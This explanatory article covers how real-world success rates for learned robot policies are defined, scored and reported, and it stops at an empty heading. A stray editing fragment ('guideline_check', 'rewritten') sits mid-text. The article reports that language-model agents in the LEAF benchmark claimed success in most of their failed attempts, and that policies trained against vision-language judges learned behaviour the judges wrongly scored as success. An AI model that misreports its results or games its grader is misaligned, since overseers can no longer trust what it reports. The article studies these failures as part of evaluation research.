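# Reliability of real-world success rates reported for learned robot policies

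## What a success rate measures

The success rate of a robot policy is the number of physical trials in which the robot completed its task, divided by the number of trials counted. A policy is the trained program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot actions. A trial, often called a "rollout" or "episode", is one attempt at a task on a real robot, from a set start to a recorded end. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) calls the success rate the dominant metric in the field. It also criticizes papers for often reporting the rate with little or no information about how many trials the robot ran, how the scene looked at the start, or what counted as success.

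### Learned policies and why they vary

A policy controls a robot in a loop. Sensors take a reading, the policy outputs an action, the motors carry it out, and the next reading shows what changed. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), illustrates the loop with a robot placing a mug. Each new image informs the next movement, and the task is complete only when the mug is physically where it should be. Policies differ mainly in where their programs came from.

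The most common method for dexterous manipulation is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and training adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the person's movements. Many of these networks start from a model that already links pictures with text, so they can also take written instructions. These are called vision-language-action (VLA) policies. In reinforcement learning, the program instead tries actions, often in simulation, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

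A newer approach uses a general-purpose language model to control the robot, without robot training. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) let nine such models choose among three commands: move the grippers to a stated position and angle, declare the task done, or give up. After each move, the model received new camera images and chose again, up to 40 actions in total. Other groups let the model write and run code during the task. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), coding agents succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations.

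A policy can succeed once and fail once from what looks like the same start. Some of this variation comes from the policy itself. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a movement, so identical images can produce different motions. Physical conditions also vary, as arms sag and camera calibration drifts. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, lists object placement, lighting and hardware wear among the small differences that can change a task's difficulty considerably. Small errors can also compound. A gripper that closes slightly off-centre tilts the mug, and the policy must then act on an image of a tilted mug, which its demonstrations may never have included. The essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* gives this compounding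 as the reason a fixed set of recorded images cannot replace interactive tests.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much a policy's score varies between repeated runs on a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. In each of 12 comparisons, Cowling ran one checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) twice on the same ten ball placements. The two scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average, and the outcome changed between runs for 40 of the 120 placements.

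### An evaluation day

To test a policy trained to pick up a mug and put it on a rack, an evaluator loads one checkpoint and arranges the initial conditions: the position of the mug, the direction of its handle, the positions of the arm and cameras, and the lighting. Barreiros and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute gave evaluators a screen that overlaid the live camera image on an image of the intended scene, and the evaluators moved objects until the two matched.

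The evaluator then starts the policy and watches. Barreiros and colleagues told their evaluators to end a trial only if the robot had succeeded, was behaving dangerously, or had stopped making progress. The evaluator records the result, puts the mug back and starts the next trial. If nine of ten trials succeed, the lab reports 90%. The ten trials form one condition because they share a policy, a task and a setting. The same policy in dimmer light would be another condition, with its own count.

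Physical trials are scarce because a person usually has to reset the scene before each one, supervise the robot and judge the result. Some are also avoided because every attempt wears the arm and the objects (Cowling replaced the felt balls at regular intervals). Even with a standard reset procedure, the *RoboDojo* (2026) benchmark took 202 minutes to run 180 trials of one policy. Many papers run only a few dozen trials per condition or fewer.

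### Decisions behind the 90%

The lab settled several things on the way to its figure, and a reader who sees only "90%" cannot recover them.

A success rate depends on the success rule, the written test that decides whether a trial counts as a success. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on real robots, a trial succeeds if the robot meets the condition at any moment, so a mug that sat on the rack for a second and then fell off would count. Time limits also affect the rate. One of the policies that Barreiros and colleagues tested turned a mug right side up in 84% of real trials when the evaluators chose when to stop. When the researchers cut the same trials off at the time limit from their simulator, the figure fell to 46%.

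A success rate also depends on which starting arrangements the evaluator picks. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested each of two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements, and got success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A lab that left out the fourth would have reported much higher success rates for the same policies.

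A success rate also depends on who scores the trials. Cowling scored the ball trials as they ran, knowing which policy was on the robot, and later checked the scores against the recordings. Of the 1,340 scores, 27 were wrong, and correcting them lowered the total from 473 successes to 463. That error rate is low, but in a condition with ten trials, one wrong score changes the success rate by ten percentage points. Leet and colleagues used a language model as the grader, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine models they tested.

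title if present, and this title has none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
A success rate depends on which trials the lab counts. Suppose the one failed mug trial ended with the arm knocking the rack off its mount. A lab that excludes that trial can report 9 of 9. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excluded any attempt in which the robot pushed hard enough to dislodge the fixtures. There is a case for this, since success depends partly on how firmly the lab has mounted its equipment, but the policy did the pushing. Labs must also decide whether a trial continues after the robot's own controller halts the arm because of a collision. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) let its language-model policy clear such errors and continue, but ended the trials of the two specialist policies there. The paper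 states this difference openly and also reports a test of its policy without error recovery.

Last, the lab tested one checkpoint, and training is partly random. Cowling trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, four times on the same 50 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four policies scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10. A lab that trained only once and got the second policy would have reported 90% for a method that averaged about 50%. Cowling always tested the final checkpoint of a run. Testing several checkpoints on the robot and reporting the best would tend to raise the figure further.

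### Trials as independent draws

To say anything about the mug policy beyond those ten attempts, one needs a model of how the results arise. The usual model treats each trial as a draw that comes up success with a fixed but unknown probability *p*, whatever happened in the other trials. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli trial. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is then

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

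and the reported rate, *k*/*n*, is an estimate of *p*. The estimate can be well off. A policy with a true *p* of 0.7 would put nine or more mugs out of ten on the rack about 15% of the time. Careful papers therefore add a confidence interval, a range computed so that, over repeated experiments, it contains the true rate a stated share of the time.

But *p* is a probability over some population of situations, and a bare percentage does not identify it. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, define it as the expected success of the policy when the starting state, and what the robot's sensors register of it, come from a distribution *D*:

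*p* = E[success | start drawn from *D*, actions chosen by the policy]

The average covers both the possible starts and the chance events within a trial. Changing *D* changes *p*, even when the policy stays the same. Suppose the mug policy succeeds 98% of the time when the handle points toward the gripper and 50% of the time when it points away. Then *p* is 0.90 if one mug in six points away, and 0.74 if half do.

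Most labs never write *D* down. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, do so by generating it: a program fills an IKEA shelf at random with doors, drawers and objects, and any lab can rebuild a given shelf from its seed number. They then separate two sources of uncertainty in the measured rate. If a lab draws *K* scenes and makes *J* attempts in each, the variance of the average is

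(σ² + *B*/*J*) / *K*

where σ² is the spread in difficulty between scenes and *B* is the chance variation within a scene. Repeating attempts in the same scene shrinks only the second term. For the mug policy with one handle in six pointing away, σ² is 0.032 and *B* is 0.058. Ten separately drawn placements, tried once each, give a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. One randomly drawn placement, tried ten times, gives about 19. Both labs would write "10 trials" in their papers.

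The model also requires *p* to stay constant during the test, with no drift in the lighting or hardware, and each trial to be independent of the others. Cowling's repeated tests provide a check on independence. If every trial had been an independent draw at its pair's average rate, about 44 of the 120 placements should have changed outcome between runs, and 40 did. Independence was therefore a decent approximation there, although placements differed somewhat in difficulty. Excluding pairs with no successes, the second run succeeded on 39 of the 56 placements where the first had succeeded and on 23 of the 44 where the first had failed.

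Treating trials as independent is a poor approximation when nobody resets the scene between them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job begins in whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. The paper warns that treating jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and that the analysis must either treat each whole run as one unit or account for the dependence between jobs.

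Using a fixed list of starting layouts also departs from the model, though less obviously. *CLIFT* reused the same layouts for every version of its policy, with 100 trials per task in each round. This makes comparisons between versions fairer, but the measured rate applies to those layouts, and extending it to others requires a separate argument that the list is representative. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), the operator shuffled the scene by hand before each trial. This avoids a fixed list, but layouts that a person chooses to look random probably don't follow a distribution that another lab could reproduce.

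### Three uses of the number

People use a success rate to describe one policy, to rank several, and to predict how a policy will do in deployment. A result of 9 successes in 10 trials can be good enough for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

A success rate requires the fewest assumptions when it only describes the trials that were run. "This checkpoint put the mug on the rack in 9 of 10 trials, from these starts, under this rule" is a record of those trials, and it stays true whatever happens later.

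The absolute success rate hardly matters for ranking policies. Barreiros and colleagues call the relative rates their most important results, because a lab can raise or lower absolute rates by making the task easier or harder. They aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because differences show best there. Ranking does require that the policies face the same test, and figures from separate papers seldom meet that requirement. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 commanded a robot arm to success in 104 of 108 attempts in trials by Bagherieh and colleagues. Leet and colleagues tested the same model and reported averages of 45% to 48% for even the strongest models, but these are progress scores, which give partial credit for steps completed. Their study also used other tasks, another robot and different software around the model, and it cut off attempts at 40 actions. The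 gap between the two results is therefore very weak evidence about which control system is better.

Prediction is the hardest use, because *D* has to resemble the kitchen or warehouse where the robot will work, and the lab chose its starts for other reasons. An owner also cares more about a day's work than a single attempt. If *p* were 0.9 in the new setting and the attempts were independent, the robot would have a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of handling twenty mugs in a row without a failure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people who want to build a policy into a larger system need to know how it fails and under what conditions the lab tested it. A mug left standing on the table and a mug smashed on the floor each count as one failed trial in the success rate, although the consequences for the owner are very different.

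## Writing the success rule before the trials

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall a trial that three of them watched together. A robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated while lowering the cup, moved it about above the table for a few seconds, then put it down and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success. The trial succeeds under the rule "The robot poured the ice into the sink" but fails under the rule they recommend, which also requires the robot to put the cup back without tipping it. Either rule would have settled the disagreement, but someone has to write it before the robot moves, because afterwards the people choosing between two reasonable rules already know which one gives the higher success rate.

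The ten mug trials give an idea of how much room there is. Suppose the evaluator's notes looked like this:

| Trials | What happened | Mug on the rack at any moment | Still there 5 s after release | Same, within 60 s | Same, on the first grasp, hitting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 | Mug on the rack in under 30 s, no trouble | success | success | success | success |
| 4 | On the rack at 26 s, slid off 2 s later | success | failure | failure | failure |
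| 5 | First grasp missed, second worked, done at 41 s | success | success | success | failure |
| 7 | Gripper knocked over a glass, done at 38 s | success | success | success | failure |
| 9 | Four grasps, done at 95 s | success | success | failure | failure |
| 10 | Arm knocked the rack off its mount | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| **Success rate** | | **90%** | **80%** | **70%** | **50%** |

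These outcomes are invented, but real rules differ in all of these ways. Each of the four rates accurately summarizes the same ten trials, and a lab that picked its rule after reading the notes could report any of them.

### The end state and its tolerance

A success rule has to specify an end state and a tolerance around it. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of these, 98 state a success criterion, and no two state the same one. Tolerances differ even on a standard task such as turning an object in the hand to a target orientation. OpenAI accepted any error below 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, while some later work allows only 0.1, about 6 degrees. If a policy's final errors followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, it would succeed in 95% of trials under the looser tolerance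 and 38% under the tighter one.

*DexTrack*, which trains a hand in simulation to follow recorded human movements, reports every success rate under two sets of thresholds. According to Abuelsamen, the two rates for the same trials can differ by nearly twenty points. Publishing both takes almost no extra work once the measurements exist, and it lets readers see how much the result depends on the threshold.

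A criterion can also leave out something a person would take for granted. In Bi-DexHands, a simulated benchmark for pairs of hands, the only success check in the code is whether an object is within 3 cm of its goal. The check ignores orientation, so an upside-down mug would pass.

Some claims can only be tested with a strict success rule. *FM-VLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy with a memory of past contact forces could keep count on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to press a button one, two or three times and then open its gripper. A trial succeeded only if the button gave exactly the right number of audible clicks, so soft taps did not count and one click too many was a failure. If "at least two clicks" had been enough, a policy that simply kept pressing would have passed without counting. In a second task, wiping a bowl, each pass had to run from rim to rim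 without losing contact. In a third, the robot searched for a block under two cups and failed if it lifted the same cup twice.

Even under the exact rule, a policy can score without counting. Li and colleagues ran six trials for each target number, so a policy that always pressed twice would succeed in 6 of 18. One of their baselines, which remembers past camera images instead of forces, also scored 6 of 18, so its score alone is no evidence that it could count. The force-memory policy scored 13 of 18. For any rule, it is worth working out before the trials start how well a policy could score without the skill being tested.

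### Meeting the condition once or holding it

Under the any-moment rule from *SOLE-R1*, the mug policy scored 90%. Bench2Dex, a simulated benchmark, instead requires the success condition to hold continuously for a set time, so that a passing contact does not count. Hold times vary widely. Among the grasping papers in Abuelsamen's survey, one requires the robot to hold the object above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. Li and colleagues required a stable ending, with the gripper open and no movement for about three seconds. Without such a requirement, an evaluator could record a success after the second click while the robot was already moving to make a third.

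The choice also determines whether a longer trial can lower the success rate. Under a rule about the final state it can, because the robot may knock down the mug it has just put up. Under an any-moment rule, extra time can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged, because nothing the robot does later can cancel a success.

A related fault is a success condition that is already met when the trial starts. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) ran a simulated task from the Toyota Research Institute's public evaluation software, in which an arm must move a box into a circle on the table. In five of the 200 starting scenes, the software registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted, so a policy that did nothing would score 2.5%. They show one of these scenes, in which the box starts directly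 above the circle.

That sounds negligible, but their policies were weak. One checkpoint had 10 successes in 200 trials, and half of them came from these five scenes. Several others scored 2.5% without ever completing the task. Kshirsagar and Rypkema excluded the five scenes and reported results over the remaining 195. A hold time would probably not have caught the problem, because a box that starts over the circle can simply stay there. The better safeguard is to check that the condition is false when the trial begins, or to run a policy that does nothing and see what it scores. (The task was not among those in Toyota's own published results.)

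### Time limits

The drop from 84% to 46% under the simulator's time limit comes from one of six such comparisons that Barreiros and colleagues made on real trials. They compared three policies on two tasks, turning a mug right side up and putting a kiwi in the centre of the table. One policy was trained only on the task being tested, one was trained on many tasks, and the third was the many-task policy after further training on the tested task.

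| Task | Policy | Evaluator decides when to stop | Simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Single-task | 84% | 46% |
| Mug | Many-task | 56% | 28% |
| Mug | Many-task, further trained | 88% | 50% |
| Kiwi | Single-task | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi | Many-task | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi | Many-task, further trained | 82% | 70% |

The policies rank in the same order under both rules, but the gaps between their success rates differ. On the kiwi task, the further-trained policy succeeded a little under twice as often as the single-task policy when evaluators chose when to stop, and three and a half times as often under the time limit.

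Barreiros and colleagues attribute the higher open-ended rates partly to the chance to make mistakes and recover. They add that extra time helped the policies trained on many tasks more, because those policies sometimes carried out the wrong task before the right one. The kiwi figures fit this last point poorly, at least in percentage points, since the time limit lowered the single-task policy's success rate by 24 points and the further-trained policy's by 12. The success rule still needs to state whether a trial counts as a success when someone asks for the kiwi and the robot moves something else first. Under an open-ended rule it counts by default, and under a short time limit it fails only because the robot runs out of time.

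A fixed time limit can waste a trial by ending it when the robot was about to finish. Letting the evaluator decide when to stop avoids this, but the success rate then depends on the evaluator's patience, since "no progress for a while" can mean ten seconds to one person and a minute to another. A lab can mostly avoid both problems by letting trials run to a generous fixed limit and recording when each success occurred. Anyone can then calculate the rate for a shorter limit without running the robot again.

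### Retries and human help

A retry can mean that the robot misses the mug and reaches for it again, as in trial 5, or that a person puts everything back and the robot starts afresh. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these in a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks. Every task contains a hidden trap, such as a transparent lid over the box that the robot must put a cube in. Language-model agents controlled the arm and had up to three attempts at each of 120 task instances. After each attempt they learned whether it had succeeded, and for most tasks the scene was reset before the next one.

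| Rule | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with no errors | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| First attempt, including errors the agent repaired | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Within three attempts | 86.7% | 82.5% |

So the same model on the same tasks can have a success rate of 7%, 50% or 87%. The ranking of the two models also changes. Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes, while GPT-6 Astra repaired more of them. The 2.5-point gap on the first attempt is only three instances out of 120, which is too few to read much into.

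Retries raise a success rate even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. Xie and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the agent, at each scene reset, with a copy that had no memory of earlier attempts. On the tasks where this was possible, GPT-6 Astra went from 45% on the first attempt to 62% within three. With its memory intact, it reached 86%. The first-attempt rate alone is not enough to calculate these figures. If every attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, three attempts would give 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%, but the memoryless agents reached only 62% because they tended to fail on the same instances each time.

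On a physical robot, a person has to set up every fresh start. Xie and colleagues therefore use first-attempt success as their main measure, and they allow repairs within the attempt because a robot working alone would have to make them too. That seems like the right default for claims about autonomy. A lab that allows fresh starts should report the number of attempts with the success rate.

Interventions, in which a person stops, corrects or rescues the robot during a trial, are harder to score. If the evaluator steadies a wobbling mug, nobody finds out whether it would have fallen. Kress-Gazit and colleagues define the success rate over autonomous runs, which implies that a rescued trial cannot be a success. Scoring it as a failure is the simplest option, but a nervous evaluator who stops the arm whenever it comes near a glass will then record a lower rate than a calm one. The written rule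 should therefore specify when a person may step in, and the evaluator should note the reason each time.

### Collisions on the way

A success rule that covers only the end state does not account for anything the robot hit along the way. In trial 7 of the mug trials table, the robot knocked over a glass but still succeeded under three of the four rules.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions as a separate yes-or-no question in a test of three policies that flip and serve a pancake. One policy succeeded in 11 of 17 trials (65%) and collided with something in two of them. A rule that forbade collisions would lower its success rate to 9 of 17 (53%) if both collisions happened during successful trials, but would leave it unchanged if both happened during failed ones. The other two policies had no collisions, so their rates would stay the same. Readers can't tell from the totals whether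 the collisions happened in successful or failed trials, so a lab that wants readers to be able to apply a stricter rule has to publish the answers for each trial.

The problem also occurs in simulation, where objects can pass through each other. Abuelsamen describes an often-quoted 94% success rate for work by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues, in which one simulated hand takes an object from another. The figure includes trials in which the simulator failed to resolve the collision and the object slipped through the giver's hand. BimanGrasp, which generates two-handed grasps, instead rejects any grasp in which the bodies overlap by more than 1.5 mm in total.

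Counting every trial with a collision as a failure would be too crude for most purposes, because brushing against a bowl is much less serious than breaking a glass. If evaluators record each collision and its effects, they can judge severity later.

### The case for lenient rules

A strict success rule can hide how a policy fails and whether it is improving. Li and colleagues tested a policy without memory on the bowl-wiping task, and it scored 0 of 18. That score does not show whether the robot wiped the bowl four times instead of three or never picked up the sponge. If a new version reliably picks up the sponge but still miscounts, the score stays at zero. Developers need a lenient rule to see this kind of early progress.

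Loosening the success rule can also make policies easier to compare statistically. Differences between policies show best at middling success rates, which is why Barreiros and colleagues aimed for them, and a looser rule can bring rates into that range.

But people often quote the percentage without its rule. A developer may know that "success" meant touching the sponge, but someone who reads the number in an abstract will probably assume a clean bowl. Using the lenient rule may also change which system scores higher, as it did for the two language models above. A lab can give both sides most of what they want by reserving the word "success" for the full task and reporting the easier milestones under their own names or as partial credit.

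The success rule should match the claim the lab hopes to make, so a stricter rule isn't always better. Requiring a 20-second hold may mostly test how well the gripper's rubber grips, which is irrelevant in a paper about planning. A claim that the robot can put away a mug needs a rule that requires the mug to stay in place, while a claim that the policy recovers from missed grasps needs one that allows a second grasp.

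### Who writes the rule and who applies it

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write the success rule and that someone else score the trials. The designer knows what the robot is supposed to do, but also fills gaps in the wording without noticing them. A scorer who has only the written rule will notice those gaps and ask about them. They also advise against using the people who recorded the demonstrations as evaluators, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well.

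For the mug policy, the written rule might be: "A trial succeeds if, within 60 seconds of the robot's first movement, the mug is on the rack and stays there for five seconds after the gripper lets go. The robot may grasp as often as it likes. If a person touches the robot or any object, the trial fails. Collisions are noted but do not fail the trial." Under this rule, the success rate for the ten trials above is 70%. Two people can test the wording quickly by scoring a few practice trials separately and comparing their scores. If an unforeseen case turns up later, the lab can amend the rule, say so, and rescore every recorded trial of every policy under the new version.

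Scoring errors remain even with a good rule. The Toyota team had a separate group recheck about 27% of the nearly 2,700 real trials its evaluators had scored. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.31% of the rechecked trials, or roughly 17. They disagreed on 6.25% of all the yes-or-no questions on the scoring sheets, including those about intermediate steps. The team also compared each recorded verdict with the one implied by the answers on the sheet, and corrected five trials as a result. Cowling's check of the ball trials found a similar error rate, 2.0%, though the same person did both rounds.

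These figures measure how consistently people apply a rule they have in front of them. They probably don't carry over to a lab with no written rule, where disagreements like the one about the ice can arise.

To see what such errors do to a rate, let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of failures that the scorer wrongly passes, and *b* the share of successes that the scorer wrongly fails. On average the measured rate is

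*m* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If *a* and *b* are both 2.3%, a policy with a true rate of 50% still measures 50%, because the errors cancel. A policy with a true rate of 98% measures about 95.8%, so its failure rate appears to be twice what it is. An error of this size hardly matters for most current research comparisons, but it would swamp the results for a policy that is supposed to fail once in a hundred trials. (Treating every disagreement as one scorer's error is itself rough. Either person may have been wrong, and the recheck misses any trial that both got wrong.)

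### Automatic scoring

In simulation, a program can read the position of every object and apply the rule itself. On a real robot this works only for what the sensors measure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example in which an arm pushes a bowl and should not touch the table. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time:

□((contact > 100) → (*z* > 0.25))

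The box means "at all times", contact is the reading of a touch sensor, and *z* is the height of the end of the arm. The formula requires the end of the arm to be above the stated height whenever the sensor registers contact. A program can check this the same way in every trial. But the formula also holds for a robot that never touches the bowl, so it can only be one part of a success rule.

Researchers have used models that interpret images and text to judge whether, for example, a mug is properly on a rack. *SOLE-R1* reports a demanding test of such judges, in which policies learned 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with only the judge's progress estimates as a reward. The researchers then compared the judge's success scores with the true results. With GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both 2025 models since replaced by newer ones, the usual failure was a high score from the judge and a low true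 one, because the policies had found behaviour that the judge wrongly scored as success. *SOLE-R1* lists three recurring errors across all the judges, including its own specialised model. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that the camera showed only partly, and gave moderate credit when an object was merely near or lined up with its goal.

This test is harsher than ordinary scoring because training rewards a policy for finding the judge's mistakes. A judge should do better when it scores a finished policy, which is not being trained against it. The third error is still worrying for any evaluation, because a mug leaning against the rack is the kind of case in which a lab needs a reliable verdict.

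A policy's own report of success is poor evidence that it succeeded. On two visually subtle tasks in Xie and colleagues' simulated benchmark, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In one case, Opus 5.5 was lowering a cube into a box when the transparent lid blocked it. It mistook the lid for the floor of the box, released the cube and reported that it had verified the placement. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Telling Opus 5.5 to verify every goal condition raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause of the failure raised the rate to 88%. An agent may reasonably decide when to stop, but something else has to judge whether it succeeded.

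For now, automatic scores need a human check, and it matters which trials the human looks at. Kshirsagar and Rypkema watched the recording of every trial that their software called a success. This catches false successes but not false failures, so it can only lower the rate. Checking a random sample of both kinds lets a lab estimate *a* and *b* and solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

*p* = (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

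Suppose a detector marks 60% of trials as successes, and the sample shows that it passes 20% of failures and misses 5% of successes. The corrected rate is 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. The correction depends on how accurately the sample measures those error rates, and the lab has to repeat the check for each policy it compares because the error rates can differ. The detector will mark more failures as successes for a policy that tends to leave mugs leaning against the rack than for one that drops them on the floor.

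## Scoring progress and time as well as success

Kress-Gazit and colleagues had three policies flip and serve a pancake. Policy C succeeded in 4 of 23 trials, and a lab that saw only that figure would probably abandon the policy. The evaluator also filled in a rubric, a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the steps of the task.

| Step | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
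| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Lifted the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Served it (overall success) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time, and nearly all its trouble came from lifting it afterwards. If it lifted the pancake as often as policy A and still served four out of every five it lifted, it would succeed in about 67% of trials. (Five lifts are a thin basis for that "four out of five", but they do tell a developer where to work.)

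Policies with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. In another test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second picked up the bar in all 20 trials, but in six of them it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

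Successful trials also vary in quality. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) applied one rubric to 2,301 videos of real robots from 23 sources. Of the successful trials, 38.9% included a harmful event (such as a drop or collision), a retry, or both. Of the failed trials, 61.2% made partial progress. Several of the sources are collections of robot failures, so these percentages probably don't describe an ordinary lab's trials.

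### From a rubric to a progress score

To turn a rubric into a progress score, a lab assigns each milestone a share of the credit, so that a complete trial earns 1. If trial *i* earns *q*ᵢ, then over *N* trials

success rate = (number of trials with *q*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

progress score = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *N*

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) calculates both figures this way from the same trials, so the second figure needs no extra robot time. For the pancake task, suppose each of the two spatulas, the flip, the lift and the serving earns a fifth of the credit. Policies A, B and C then score 93%, 86% and 68%.

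Labs handle lost progress differently. *TF²-Steering* (2026) scores each trial by the furthest milestone completed. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) normally awards credit for the final stable state, so a robot that lifts an object and then drops it may receive no credit. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) stops scoring at the first failed stage, so later stages earn zero.

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a set of 30 tabletop tasks on real robots, also deducts points for retries. In its drawer task, the robot earns 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for returning the arm to its starting position. It loses half a point for each retry. The scores from ten trials are added to give a total out of 100.

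### Credit for a closed drawer

Three of the five policies that Yakefu and colleagues tested never opened the drawer, yet two of those three scored 50. A policy earns that score if it reaches the handle and turns the gripper in all ten trials but never pulls the drawer open. Another policy opened the drawer in four of ten trials and scored 60.5. The ten-point gap gives little indication that the higher-scoring policy sometimes opens the drawer and the other two never do.

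Partial credit can even reverse the ranking of two policies. On folding a dishcloth, π0.5 succeeded twice in ten trials and scored 24, while its predecessor π0 never succeeded and scored 32. *EgoHumanoid-V2* awards a third of the credit for a laptop-closing task once the robot's hand is in a suitable position above the lid. This information is useful during development, but a robot can receive that credit without closing the laptop.

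The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. *TF²-Steering* gives 0.6 for a first stroke across a whiteboard, and 0.8 for moving liquid with a dropper but not yet putting the dropper back. Other researchers could defend quite different weights. In the pancake task, suppose the weights were 0.05 for each spatula, 0.1 for the flip, 0.3 for the lift and 0.5 for the serving. Policy C's score would then fall from 68% to 35% for the same behavior.

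A ranking can hold even when the weights are arbitrary, though. Policy A did at least as well as the other two at every step, so no set of positive weights can put it behind them. Policy C beat policy B only on the flip, by 6 percentage points, and trailed by almost 50 on each of the two later steps. To put C ahead of B, the flip would need about eight times the combined weight of lifting and serving. A lab can run this check on any rubric before relying on its ranking.

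Navasardyan and colleagues instead adjusted their weights until the scores matched human feedback on a sample of trials. A trial starts at 5 points if the robot completes the task, and otherwise at 4 times the share of milestones reached. It loses 0.5 points for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, 0.5 for one or two retries or 1 for three or more, and 1 for leaving an unfinished task in an unrecoverable state. A trial that makes any progress scores at least 1. The mug trial with four grasps would score 4. The trial in which the arm knocked over a glass would score 4.5 if the glass survived and 3 if it broke.

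Two people who had not helped set these weights then compared pairs of trials. The score matched their preferences 80% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. In earlier human comparisons from the shared benchmark RoboArena, the score matched the evaluators' preferences 91% of the time when one trial had succeeded and the other had failed. But when the evaluators had rated two successful trials equally good, the score tied them only 35% of the time, mostly because it deducted points for retries and minor harm that the evaluators had ignored. Human feedback therefore doesn't determine a single correct set of weights, because the answers depend on whom a lab asks and how it words the question.

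*BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives its weights from 4,000 recorded trials instead of asking people for them. The deduction for each type of error is based on how often trials containing that error ended in failure. This makes the weights traceable, but how often an error accompanies failure is different from how severe it is. If a policy broke a glass on every successful trip to the rack, glass-breaking would look nearly harmless. Xue and colleagues also note that the weights are specific to the policy and tasks they were derived from.

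Detailed scoring takes more judgment than pass-or-fail scoring, and models are still poor at some of it. Navasardyan and colleagues tested eleven models that interpret video. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 90% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible answers) when judging whether the task was complete, but only 57% when judging the severity of harm. Its score exactly matched the reference score in 58% of trials. A model drafted the reference labels, and people reviewed about half of them.

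The usual response to the closed-drawer problem is to report progress alongside success. *Mind2Act World* (2026) does this because a progress score alone can reward work that never completes the task. Its score reaches 100 if and only if the trial succeeds. This keeps readers from mistaking a score of 50 for a half-working policy, but the weights for partial credit are still arbitrary. Publishing the count for each milestone, as in the pancake table, helps more because readers can apply their own weights.

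Progress scores are most useful when successes are rare. When Yakefu and colleagues had robots sort three books onto a shelf, π0.5 never succeeded but scored 60, while a version of π0 trained on many tasks succeeded once and scored 26.5. π0 has the higher success rate only because of a single trial, so the progress score is probably the better guide. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that partial credit tends to separate policies in fewer trials, but this gain depends on trials differing in the milestones they reach. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the partial score added almost no information because 80% of trials at hanging up tools earned exactly one third of the credit.

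### Scores from sensor readings

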